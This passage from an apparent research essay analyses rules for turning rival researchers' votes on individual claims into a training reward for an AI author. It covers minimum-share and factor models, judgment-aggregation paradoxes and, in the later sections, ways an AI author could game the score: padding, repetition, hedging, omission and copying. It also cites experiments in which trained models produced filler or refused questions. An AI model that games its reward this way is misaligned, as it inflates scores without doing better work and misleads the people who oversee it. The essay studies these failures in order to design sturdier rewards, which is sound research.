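*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) acknowledges this weakness and proposes a softer version. Each group's share a gets the weight e^(α(b − a)), where b is the lowest share, so groups with lower shares count for more. (A second parameter can give larger groups more weight.) With α = 0, C2 gets the plain average of 0.50. With α = 5 it gets 0.28, and as α grows the score approaches 0.20. A softer rule is better for training in that the author gains something by convincing the interpretability researchers even if the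 theorists don't change their votes.

Polis, where people vote on one another's comments, multiplies the shares instead. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula, in which A is the number of people in a group who agree and V is the number who voted:

> score(s) = the product of (A + 1) / (V + 2) over all the groups

Adding 1 to the number of endorsements and 2 to the number of raters pulls small samples towards one half. The table leaves out these additions, but they matter on a small panel. If all five raters in each of three schools endorse a claim, it scores (6/7)³, or 0.63. The product also shrinks as the number of schools grows. A claim with 80% support in every school scores 0.64 with two schools and 0.51 with three, so comparing the two panels requires taking the square root of the first score and the cube root of the second.

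In practice the two rules often give similar results. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) used the lowest share on Polis conversations with two opinion groups and found that it closely tracked the product.

They can diverge when the groups differ in size. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, give an example with groups of 70 and 30 people and a statement that 60 of the 100 approve:

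| Who approves | Share in each group | Lowest share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 of 70 and 18 of 30 | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 30 of 70 and 30 of 30 | 0.43 and 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The second statement has the higher product, although most of the larger group rejects it. This seems a good reason to use the lowest share instead when one school on the panel has more members than another.

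Blair and colleagues also describe a family of averages, the *p-means*, that runs from the ordinary average (p = 1) to the lowest share (p = −∞). With equal weight for each school, C2 scores 0.50 at p = 1, 0.43 at p = 0, 0.36 at p = −1 and 0.20 at p = −∞. The right value of p depends on how much one school's dissent should count, which the mathematics doesn't determine.

### A rule that learns the viewpoints

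Community Notes, which Twitter first called Birdwatch, does not need to know who belongs to which group. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe a model that predicts whether a user u will rate a note n as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0):

> predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The baseline μ is how readily people rate notes helpful in general, and i_u is the rater's leniency. The numbers f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The product of f_u and f_n is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's score is i_n, the helpfulness that remains after accounting for the other terms.

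Suppose a panel used the model with μ = 0.2 and gave every rater a leniency of 0.1. C2 has a viewpoint of 0.6 and a score of 0.2. An empirical researcher with a viewpoint of 0.7 gets a predicted rating of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 + (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.92, while a theorist at −0.7 gets 0.08. If C1 has a viewpoint of 0 and a score of 0.6, the predicted rating is 0.9 for both. In this model, much of C2's support comes from which side the raters are on, while almost none of C1's does.

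To find these numbers, the program minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values:

> Σ (rating − prediction)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The penalty on the first three terms is five times the penalty on the viewpoints. The model therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible, and a note gets a high score only if people with different viewpoints rate it helpful. In the 2022 version, a note needed a score of at least 0.40 to appear publicly as helpful, and a score of −0.08 or less marked it as unhelpful.

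Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, surveyed people who saw a potentially misleading post either alone or with a note. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the model were 41% less likely to agree with the post than people who saw no note. The figure was 22% for notes chosen by a simpler rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful". Respondents also found the model's notes more helpful than those chosen by the simpler rule, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

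The 41% reduction is probably an overestimate, because the team used that survey to choose among several algorithms. A second survey, in April 2022, found a 26% reduction. In a separate experiment on the platform, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share the posts. These results are good evidence that the rule finds notes that inform people and appeal to both parties, but only indirect evidence about research claims, where raters may disagree about what a word means or what a test can show.

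### Two rules in a peace process

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that used both the lowest share and the factor model. The project ran from April to July 2024 with three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Each group first held its own dialogue, and then about 120 people took part in a joint one.

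Participants wrote statements and voted on a sample of each other's, and software predicted the missing votes. The organisers then drew up two shortlists. The first contained statements whose predicted share of support was above a threshold in every one of many demographic groups. One low prediction for a minor subgroup, perhaps a mistaken one, could therefore exclude a promising statement, so the organisers used the Community Notes model for the second list. They kept every statement that appeared on either list.

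A language model condensed these into a few collective statements, which experts from the different sides reviewed. Everyone then voted on the final wording. The organisers used no predictions and scored each statement by the lowest share of support it got from any of the three main groups. Five demands to world leaders scored between 90% and 94%, and five messages to people in the region scored between 84% and 96%.

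The participants were all peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, and there was no comparison group, so how much the formulas contributed is unknown. The division of labour still looks sensible for the proposed scheme, where predicted votes could guide most of the training while real votes and a simple rule decide the cases that matter.

Konya and colleagues warn that scoring by agreement may favour bland, abstract statements over concrete ones. Dong and colleagues tested one version of this concern, that ambiguous comments score higher. They had language models play people with different views and judge what each Polis comment would permit, then treated disagreement among these simulated raters as a sign of ambiguity. More ambiguous comments did not get significantly higher cross-group scores in any of four conversations. But the people who wrote the comments were not rewarded for high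 scores, so the result is weak evidence about an AI author that is.

### Raters and groups

The three rules make different demands on a panel:

| Rule | Does the designer need to know the schools? | What it needs from raters |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest share | Yes | Enough votes from every school on every claim |
| Polis product | No, since software can find groups in the votes | Many people who vote on many of the same claims |
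| Factor model | No | In 2022, at least 5 ratings per note and 10 per rater |

Fifteen raters who all vote on 30 claims would pass the factor model's minimum. But Birdwatch's model estimated viewpoints from 124,241 ratings by 3,261 people, and 450 votes are very little data for the same calculation. The model also used a single scale of viewpoints. That would fit the invented table, where the empirical school is always the most favourable and the theory school the least, but not a claim about a probe that only interpretability researchers trust. Wojcik and colleagues found that a second scale barely improved predictions, but their raters were American Twitter users, so the result may not hold for alignment researchers.

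Copying one of Birdwatch's rater filters would also be a mistake on a research panel. After a first round of scoring, the program dropped raters who had matched the provisional labels less than 66% of the time. This and a filter on people who wrote poor notes removed about half of the raters. A cross-school panel needs to hear from theorists who often reject what others accept, and the 66% rule could remove them.

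Using software to find the groups is also risky. Polis clusters people by their votes, and Blair and colleagues show that its rankings can depend heavily on the clusters. They applied its method to a survey from the 2007 French presidential election, in which voters could approve several candidates. François Bayrou, a centrist, had the highest approval (47%), but the Polis method ranked him 11th of 12. The rankings also became unreliable when more than half of the votes were missing, and about 85% are missing in a typical Polis conversation.

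A panel can avoid the missing votes by asking everyone about every claim. It still has to decide who belongs to which school, and many researchers hold mixed views. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* mentions a simple alternative to clustering, defining groups by people's responses to a few hand-picked comments. Before seeing any papers, raters could say whether they agree that "Tests of current models tell us little about far more capable ones." Their answers would probably indicate their school better than the label they give themselves.

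Blair and colleagues would replace fixed groups with divisions based on the claims themselves. Each claim divides the raters into those who endorse it and those who don't, and a good bridging claim does well on both sides of many such divisions. Suppose each school has 20 raters. By the table, 30 of the 60 endorse C2 and 48 endorse 3a. If those 48 include 28 of C2's supporters and 20 of its opponents, 3a's lower share across that division is 20/30, or 0.67. C1 would be much less useful for dividing the panel, because only four people reject it. This method seems most valuable as a check on the schools. If a claim scores well across the three schools but badly across several of these divisions, the designer has probably drawn the boundaries between schools in the wrong place.

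### From claims to a document

The simplest document score is the average of the claims' lowest shares. For the invented text it gives:

| Items in the average | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| C1, C2 and 3a | (0.90 + 0.20 + 0.70) / 3 | 0.60 |
| C1, C2 and 3b | (0.90 + 0.20 + 0.05) / 3 | 0.38 |
| C1, C2, 3a, L1 and L2 | (0.90 + 0.20 + 0.70 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 5 | 0.40 |
| One vote on the whole text | Lowest of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.80 | 0.70 |

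The vote on the whole text gives the highest score and doesn't show that only a fifth of theorists accept C2. The gap of 10 or 30 points between it and the other scores isn't necessarily an error, because a person who endorses a paper may mean only that it is good on balance. The designer therefore shouldn't compare a whole-text score with a claim-level one, or use the same pass mark for both.

The two links lower the score by 0.20. An author could regain those points by deleting "This shows that" and "therefore", but the paper would be worse. One remedy is to give claims and links half the score each, and to count a missing link as zero when a conclusion has no stated support. The text would then score (0.60 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.35 with its weak links and 0.30 without them.

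Equal weights also give C1 as much influence as the paper's conclusion. Instead, the designer could give the main claim more weight or a veto:

| Rule, with C3 as the main claim | Score with 3a | Score with 3b |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| C3 counts for half, C1 and C2 for a quarter each | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Veto: the text scores 0 if C3 is below 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Cap: the text can't score higher than C3 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

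The veto is the clearest way to stop a paper from earning a good score with sound measurements and an unacceptable conclusion. But it treats 0.49 and 0.51 very differently, and an author below the threshold gets zero however much it improves the rest. The cap has no threshold, but with 3b the text still scores 0.05 however much the author improves C1 and C2. Neither rule does anything about C2, which could damage the argument just as much, and both fail if the author can name a harmless sentence as its main claim.

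Raters could set the weights by ranking the claims in a separate question, because claims with similar agreement can differ in importance. The peacebuilders' five demands to world leaders had almost the same level of agreement, but when people ranked them, the demand for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages scored 0.88, and the other four scored between 0.27 and 0.33. A statement got one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. Konya and colleagues averaged the points within each group and then across groups, so larger groups had no more influence than smaller ones.

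The same method may change scores little when the schools disagree about importance. Suppose the empirical school ranks the claims C1, C3, C2, the theory school C3, C2, C1, and the interpretability school C2, C3, C1. C1, C2 and C3 then get weights of about 30%, 33% and 36%, and the text with 3a scores 0.59 instead of 0.60. Weights make much difference only when the schools broadly agree on what matters. Weights could also limit padding if raters gave almost none to trivial claims.

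### Which step comes first?

The calculations so far take the lowest share for each claim and then average over the claims. A designer could also average each school's votes over the whole text and then take the lowest average. Suppose there are two schools and two claims, and each school unanimously endorses only the claim that the other rejects:

| | School A | School B | Lowest share |
|---|---|---|---|
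| Claim P | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claim Q | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

Averaging each claim's lowest share gives 0, but averaging each school's shares first and then taking the lowest mean gives 0.5. The second method can never give a lower score than the first, since a claim's lowest share is no higher than any one school's share. The two methods give the same score when one school has the lowest share on every claim. In the invented text, the theorists always have the lowest share, so both methods give 0.60.

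Averaging by school first would reward a text that offers each school something it likes, even if the schools accept none of the same claims. Combining the schools' votes on each claim first seems better for the proposed scheme, which aims to find statements that rival schools both accept. The school averages are still worth reporting because they help explain a low score. If a text scores 0, school averages of 0.5 mean the schools disagreed, while averages of 0 mean no school was convinced. Neither order checks whether the claims that pass are logically consistent with one another.

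### Noise in the lowest share

A panel never observes a school's true endorsement share, only the votes of a few members. Suppose 80% of each school would endorse a claim, and the designer picks five raters at random from each of three schools. Each observed share is right on average, but the rule selects whichever came out lowest. If X is the number of endorsements from one school, the expected lowest share is

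> (1/5) × Σ P(X ≥ k)³ for k = 1 to 5, which is about 0.65

Chance alone therefore lowers the claim's score by 15 points on average. About one time in six, the lowest observed share would be 0.40 or less. All three schools would reach 0.80 only 40% of the time, so a pass mark of 0.80 would fail most claims that deserve exactly that score.

The loss is larger for claims on which the schools agree. They disagree on C2, which has true shares of 0.80, 0.20 and 0.50. With five raters per school, its expected lowest share is 0.18, only 2 points below its true score, because the theorists' share is so far below the others that chance rarely changes which school comes last. Noise therefore narrows the gap in scores between disputed and widely accepted claims, and the reward depends on that gap.

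Averaging over 30 claims makes the document score steadier but doesn't remove this bias. Adding raters reduces it slowly. With 20 per school, the expected lowest share of the 80% claim rises to 0.72, but 30 claims then need 1,800 votes instead of 450. The plain product has no such bias if the schools vote independently, since its expected value is the true 0.51. Adding the numbers that Polis uses for small samples lowers that expected value to 0.36.

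The scores would at least be comparable if every school had the same number of raters for every claim. Otherwise a claim could lose points because several theorists felt unqualified to judge it and the lowest share came from a smaller, noisier group. A designer with few raters might do better to have 20 per school judge the eight most important claims (480 votes) than to have five per school judge 30 claims.

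## Can votes on single claims add up to an incoherent verdict?

Votes on single claims can contradict one another even if every rater is perfectly consistent. Suppose a paper about the fine-tuning method makes three claims:

- **p:** The method generalizes.
- **q:** Deceptive answers are the failure that matters most.
- **r:** The method should be scaled up.

Everyone on the panel agrees that r holds exactly when p and q both do. To keep the example small, each school votes as one:

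| School | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | yes | yes | yes |
| Interpretability | yes | no | no |
| Theory | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

The interpretability researchers worry more about other failures than about deceptive answers, and the theorists doubt that the method generalizes. Each school's votes are consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for scaling up and then rejects scaling up.

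Votes on single claims can add up to an incoherent verdict, a problem known as the *discursive dilemma*. Legal scholars noticed it in courts where three judges decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it. Each question can get two yes votes while only one judge says yes to both. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) explains that each premise has a majority, but the majorities consist of different people. In another of the paper's examples, employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Most agree that the danger is serious, most that the device works, and most that they can bear the cost. But each employee rejects one of the three premises, so they all vote against buying it.

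Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, shows that majority voting cannot produce an incoherent verdict if all the logical connections between claims can be written as conditions on at most two claims at a time, such as "If r is true, so is p." The danger comes from linked premises, such as p and q in "If p and q are true, so is r," because that condition involves three claims.

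### List and Pettit's theorem

Replacing majority voting with another rule doesn't solve the problem in general. List and Pettit consider a panel that votes on at least two claims, on whether both are true, and on the denial of that. They prove that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** The rule works for every combination of ballots, provided that each ballot is complete and logically consistent.
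- **Anonymity:** It makes no difference who cast which vote.
- **Systematicity:** The verdict on a claim depends only on the votes on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.
- **Rationality:** The panel accepts each claim or its denial, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from the claims it has accepted.

In the example, the claims p, q and not-r each have two votes out of three, so anonymity and systematicity require the rule to accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it must also accept r, which follows from p and q but contradicts not-r. If it accepts none, it must accept r because it has rejected not-r. But r implies p, which it has also rejected. List and Pettit extend this to larger odd panels by adding pairs of raters with opposite ballots. On an even panel, a tie is enough to cause the failure.

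Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, points out that such theorems still leave many aggregation rules to choose from, each with a different defect.

Majority voting gives a coherent verdict if an odd number of raters can be arranged in a line so that, on every claim, all the yes votes are on one side and all the no votes are on the other. The majority then agrees with the middle rater on every claim. The line resembles the single scale of viewpoints in the Community Notes model. The three schools can't be arranged this way on p, q and r because each is alone on one claim, so all three would have to be at an end of the line, which has only two ends.

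A research panel can give up completeness, the requirement to accept either the claim or its denial for every claim, more easily than most groups can. When it scores a paper, it can leave a claim undecided and give it a low score. List and Pettit warn that most groups couldn't get anything done if they decided only when nearly everyone agreed.

### Starting from the premises or from the conclusion

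Courts have two traditional ways to avoid an incoherent verdict, and *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2012) defines both for any group. Under the *premise-based procedure*, the panel votes on the premises and infers the conclusion. Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, it votes only on the conclusion and leaves the premises undecided.

| Procedure | What the panel accepts | What it would reward in a research text |
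|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | p, q and therefore r | Premises with majority support, plus whatever follows from them |
| Conclusion-based | not-r, with no verdict on p or q | An acceptable conclusion, however bad the argument for it |

The premise-based procedure encourages an author to find evidence for each step. But it would give a paper full credit for recommending r, which two of the three schools reject, and that defeats the purpose of a cross-school panel. The conclusion-based procedure follows the majority in rejecting r, but the author doesn't learn which premise to work on. It would also give a high score to a paper that recommended against scaling up for a foolish reason.

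The panel must also agree on which claims are premises. List and Pettit note that one person's premise can be another's conclusion. A theorist might be surer that nobody should scale up the method than of anything else in the paper, and judge p in that light. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, study panels that vote on claims in sequence and let earlier verdicts settle later ones. In the example, the sequence decides everything:

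| The panel votes on | It then infers | Final verdict on p, q, r | Whose view is this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | r | yes, yes, yes | Empirical school |
| p and r | not-q | yes, no, no | Interpretability school |
| q and r | not-p | no, yes, no | Theory school |

Whoever sets the agenda can therefore choose the winning school. Raters can also manipulate the result. If the panel votes on p and q first, the theorists can block r by voting against q, even though they believe q. Dietrich and List show that separate votes with a fixed threshold don't have this weakness, since nobody can make the verdict on a claim match their own view by voting dishonestly.

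For training, it seems best to score r by its own vote and use the votes on p and q as feedback. The author would get no credit for a conclusion that most raters reject, but could still see which premises raters disagreed with.

### How high the threshold must be

If each rater is consistent, the claims they accept unanimously are consistent with each other. But in the example, a unanimity rule leaves p, q and r all undecided, because the schools agree only that r depends on p and q.

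Dietrich and List found exactly how far below unanimity a panel can safely go. A *minimal inconsistent set* is a group of claims that contradict one another but become consistent if any one of them is removed. In the example, the largest is {p, q, not-r}. If the largest such set has k claims and every claim faces the same threshold, the panel is certain to avoid contradiction exactly when

> the required share of votes is greater than (k − 1) / k

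Here k is 3, so a claim needs more than two-thirds of the votes, which means at least 11 out of 15. In the example, p, q and not-r each get exactly two-thirds, so they all fall just short.

We can prove that this is enough by counting rejections. Suppose p, q and not-r all passed. Fewer than a third of the raters rejected each claim, so there were fewer rejections in total than raters. But every consistent rater must reject at least one of the three, so there were at least as many rejections as raters. This is a contradiction, so the three claims can't all pass.

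This argument holds only if the same people vote on all three claims and abstainers count in the total. The "Outside my competence" option proposed earlier removes abstainers from the total. Suppose one third of the panel abstains on p, another third on q and the rest on not-r, and everyone endorses the other two claims. Each claim then gets 100% of the votes cast, so all three pass even though they contradict each other.

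The value of k also depends on what is on the ballot. If inference links are rated too, so that raters vote separately on whether r depends on p and q, the largest set has four members and the threshold rises to three-quarters. The reconstructed arguments in Ryu and colleagues' collection had about eight premises on average. If a conclusion needs all eight, k is 9 and a claim must get 14 votes out of 15. Few alignment arguments are strictly deductive, so outright contradictions of this size are probably rare. The result is a large improvement on an earlier one that List and Pettit cite, where k counts every claim on the ballot. With 30 claims, that rule would require all 15 votes.

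The guarantee also holds for a panel where every school must pass the threshold. Suppose p, q and not-r each won more than two-thirds of one school, the theorists. By the same count, at least one theorist endorsed all three, which no consistent person would do. Requiring the other schools to pass each claim too can only make it harder for a claim to pass. In Dietrich and List's general version, a rule is consistent exactly when any groups large enough to pass the members of a minimal inconsistent set must have at least one person in common.

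So under the lowest-share rule, a pass mark above two-thirds prevents contradictions when k is 3. Agreement between schools isn't enough to prevent them. If each school splits evenly among the three voting patterns in the example, then p, q and not-r each get two-thirds of the vote in every school, and all three would clear a 60% pass mark.

On a panel as small as five raters per school, a claim needs four votes in each school to meet the higher mark. Sampling noise makes this 80% pass mark very unreliable.

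A consistent panel may also accept the premises without accepting the conclusion. If 80% endorse each of the premises p and q, and 60% endorse the conclusion r, then p and q pass a two-thirds threshold while r stays undecided. Dietrich and List show that when k is 3 or more, only unanimity rules this out. This hardly seems a fault in a reward, because r is false if either premise is false, so raters have more reason to doubt it.

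### Popular claims that few people jointly endorse

A text can be consistent and popular claim by claim even if many raters reject part of it. Suppose it has ten claims and 95% of raters endorse each. The share who endorse all ten is at least

> 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.50

If 19 of 20 raters (95%) endorse each of ten claims, the share who endorse all ten depends on how the rejections are spread. It is 50% if a different rater rejects each claim, 95% if the same rater rejects all ten, and about 60% (0.95¹⁰) if rejections are independent. With 20 such claims, there may be no rater who endorses the whole text.

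This matters less when the claims are separate measurements, because a reader can use nine of them and ignore the tenth. If an argument needs all ten of its claims as premises, half the panel may reject it by each rejecting one premise, while the average score is still 95%.

Full joint endorsement would be too much to ask of most research. Bright, Dang and Heesen (2017) argue in *A Role for Judgment Aggregation in Coauthoring Scientific Papers* that even coauthors needn't all endorse every claim in their paper, partly because some claims depend on expertise that only a few of them have. They report that at least two of the three of them support each claim in their own paper. They defend majority voting as a test of whether coauthors have discussed their results enough. To pass, the claims with majority support must be consistent. A panel of rivals who vote separately can't rely on discussion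 to remove a contradiction, but the designer can still calculate the joint share from the ballots already cast.

### Does a reward need a coherent verdict?

List and Pettit reject inconsistent verdicts because it is hard to see how they could guide action. That is a problem for a court that must decide whether a defendant is liable, or a company that must decide whether to scale up a method. A reward only has to give better texts higher numbers, so it does no harm if a good paper for r and a good paper against it both score well.

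But the same votes can also spoil the ranking. Suppose again that each school is split evenly among the three voting patterns, and that everyone who rejects r endorses not-r. Each claim's lowest share is then the same as its share in the whole panel, and averaging gives these document scores:

| The text asserts | Document score | Raters who endorse all of it |
|---|---|---|
| p, q, r | 0.56 | One third |
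| p, not-q, not-r | 0.56 | One third |
| not-p, q, not-r | 0.56 | One third |
| p, q, not-r | 0.67 | None |

The last text contradicts itself by every rater's own standards, and it gets the highest score.

The size of the gaps between scores matters as well as their order, because training could greatly enlarge this small lead. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the ideal result of a standard training method. It multiplies the original probability of a text by e^(β × reward), where β is how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model. With β = 10, a lead of 0.11 roughly triples the probability of the contradictory text relative to a consistent one. With β = 50, the factor is about 260.

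Asking raters to compare whole texts wouldn't guarantee a usable order either. If three schools rank three texts A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Grandi shows that this cycle and the discursive dilemma have the same logical structure. According to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), a rule that combines rankings without making anyone a dictator or giving anyone a veto must let the comparison of two options depend partly on other options. Standard reward learning has this dependence. Halpern and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, it ranks a text by how often raters prefer it to one drawn at random from the pool, so changing the pool can change the order. The document score avoids cycles because it gives each text its own number.

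The joint share can help detect contradictions. If one rater with a consistent ballot endorses every claim in a paper's main argument, those claims can't contradict one another. If nobody does, the claims may be contradictory or the argument may just be long, so a person should look for a contradiction before the author gets any reward. Checking the joint share is much easier than searching in advance for every way a set of claims could produce an inconsistent verdict, which Endriss and colleagues found to be typically intractable even for claims already written in formal logic.

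## How could an AI author raise its score without doing better research?

An author can get an undeserved score without contradicting itself. With the votes from the section on scoring rules, the example text scored 0.60, the average of 0.90 for C1, 0.20 for C2 and 0.70 for 3a, the modest reading of C3. Suppose the author adds seven sentences such as "Deceptive answers can mislead users", and each gets a cross-school score of 0.95. The document score rises to

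> (0.90 + 0.20 + 0.70 + 7 × 0.95) / 10 = 0.845

although the research is the same as before. Sentences like these are *padding*: every school will endorse them, and they contribute nothing to the research. Other changes of wording also work:

- **Repetition:** The author restates C1 four times in new words. If each version scores 0.90, the average is 0.77.
- **Selective splitting:** Many extractors work sentence by sentence, so the author spreads C1 over four short sentences and puts C2 and 3a into one long one. Anyone who rejects C2 must reject the combined claim, so it scores 0.20 at most. The average can still reach 0.76, because four good scores outweigh one bad one.
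- **Hedging:** C2 becomes "The model may in some respects have become more honest." Hardly anyone can deny that, so suppose it scores 0.95. The text then scores 0.85.
- **Omission:** The author deletes C2 and lets readers infer it, which gives 0.80.

Adding one hedge raises the score as much as adding seven truisms, and it's harder to object to because careful researchers hedge too. If the evidence supports only the weaker claim, the hedge improves the paper. It is an exploit if the author could have defended a stronger claim, or if the rest of the paper still encourages readers to believe the original C2.

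An AI author has an especially strong incentive to omit its main thesis when that thesis is bold. If the text includes 3b, the claim about systems far beyond human ability, it scores 0.38. If the author stops after C2, the text scores 0.55, and a title like "Towards honest superintelligence" can still suggest the thesis. The author can get the same effect by wording the claim so ambiguously that the extractor discards it.

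### Padding in factuality scores

The closest evidence comes from fact-checking, where scores are also averages over claims. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a model asked for a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. To see how far this goes, they wrote sample biographies of five people in two bad styles. The uninformative style consisted of sentences like "Song Kang won't live forever", and the repetitive style restated one easy fact about the person. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote more in each style, and the team tuned models on the results. They then scored biographies from the tuned models with FActScore, and again with a correction called CORE:

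| Mistral's biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |

GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 82.2% after the same training in the uninformative style, far above the score for Mistral's normal biographies. CORE cut GPT-2's score to 0.7%.

Padding could also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues took normal biographies, falsified about half of the correct facts and added filler. With enough filler, the falsified biographies outscored the originals. In one version of the test, fewer than ten repetitive sentences were enough. With CORE, the falsified biographies never outscored the originals.

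The experiment shows that padding can easily inflate the score, but because people taught these models to pad, it leaves open whether a model would learn to do so on its own.

### What models learn when the score is the reward

Training experiments come closer to the proposed scheme. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a Llama model to give long, accurate answers. Their reward has three terms:

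> R = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × [the answer beats a reference answer]

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that a web search supports. The first term is close to FActScore, and the second rewards detail. The third adds μ if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model, which is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful.

In an early experiment, the model had to say who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could offer information on immigration law instead. It then gave a long list of facts about immigration law, so the answer was detailed and accurate, but almost none of it was about Wildes.

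Chen and colleagues then trained models with different combinations of the terms. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, which was not used in the training, preferred the new model's answer to the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
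| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail produced the highest precision and the least popular answers. Chen and colleagues found that the model had inflated its scores for both with true, general statements that had little to do with the question. The relevance term fixed most of this, but the problem returned when they put more weight on detail.

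In a later independent study, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained this method and four others. They found that the reward rose with the amount of "filler" in a biography, meaning claims that are true but don't address the prompt. In their first run, which left out the relevance term, the model responded that it had no information about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, then described what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 for factuality and 0 for relevance. The relevance term adds at most 0.1 to the full reward, so including it would have made little difference.

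These results are good evidence that the reward favours filler, but weaker evidence that training on the reward produces more filler. The retrained model put filler in 36% of its biographies, while other methods that gave long answers did so in up to about 46%. Amatya and colleagues also used only about a tenth of the original training steps. That may be why the relevance term made no measurable difference in their rerun, although Chen and colleagues had found a clear benefit.

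A model can also learn during training to exploit a reward for single sentences. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes small reasoning models that got +1 for each step consistent with the source and −1 for every other step. They learned to write correct steps that added no information.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show what can happen when a designer blocks one trick at a time. They rewarded models for the share of sentences that the source passages supported. Copied sentences nearly always pass that test, so copying is the easiest way to earn a high reward. The table gives their results for a Qwen model on one set of questions. "Empty" sentences are ones that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

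| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% |

With only the reward, the model copied and almost stopped writing. The penalty for copying worked as intended, but the model then declined most of the questions, and two-thirds of its sentences were empty. On a panel, a penalty for truisms might similarly lead the author to hedge, and a penalty for hedging might lead it to omit claims.

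Part of the problem is that ordinary training gives every word of an answer the same credit, so good and empty sentences are rewarded or penalized together. The proposed document score would have the same problem. Pham and colleagues instead give credit to individual sentences. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it itself, it goes beyond the question, and the sources support it. Training compares each sentence with every other sentence sampled for that question. In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, this method lowered the error rate of the sentences the models wrote themselves and increased the number of supported ones. Two language models compared whole answers and rated those from this method about equal to the original model's and above those from every other training method.

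Crediting each sentence separately would be riskier with rival schools. C2 would earn less than C1, so training would make sentences like C2 rarer, even if the empirical school is right about C2. The model should usually drop an unsupported sentence when the question has an agreed source, but in alignment research that sentence may be the claim that most needs an argument.

### Weighting claims by surprise

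CORE attacks padding and repetition before anyone checks the claims. From the full list, it selects the set with the largest total weight, subject to two conditions:

1. No selected claim entails another. "Adil Rami plays football" and "Adil Rami is a professional footballer" can't both stay, because the second entails the first.
2. At least a set share of the selected claims must follow from the sentences they came from, which guards against bad extraction.

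A claim's weight is the negative logarithm of its prior probability:

> w(c) = −log P(c | what is true of almost anything of this kind)

For biographies, the background consists of statements such as "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X is famous". A small language model estimates how likely a claim is given each statement, and the highest estimate sets the claim's weight. A near-certain claim gets a weight close to zero, and a second check removes claims that the background entails.

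The weights also work against an author who claims every outcome. Someone who doesn't know how a coin landed could write that it landed heads and that it landed tails, and one of the two claims would be true. CORE can keep the false combined claim, "The coin lands head and tail", instead of the two separate claims.

CORE uses the weights only to choose claims. The final score is still the plain share of chosen claims that are true. A panel could go further and weight the average itself. Suppose informed readers would have given each truism a 99% chance of being true before they saw the paper, and C1, C2 and 3a a 50% chance each. With natural logarithms, a truism weighs 0.01 and each of the other claims 0.69, so the padded text scores

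> (0.69 × 1.80 + 7 × 0.01 × 0.95) / (3 × 0.69 + 7 × 0.01) ≈ 0.61

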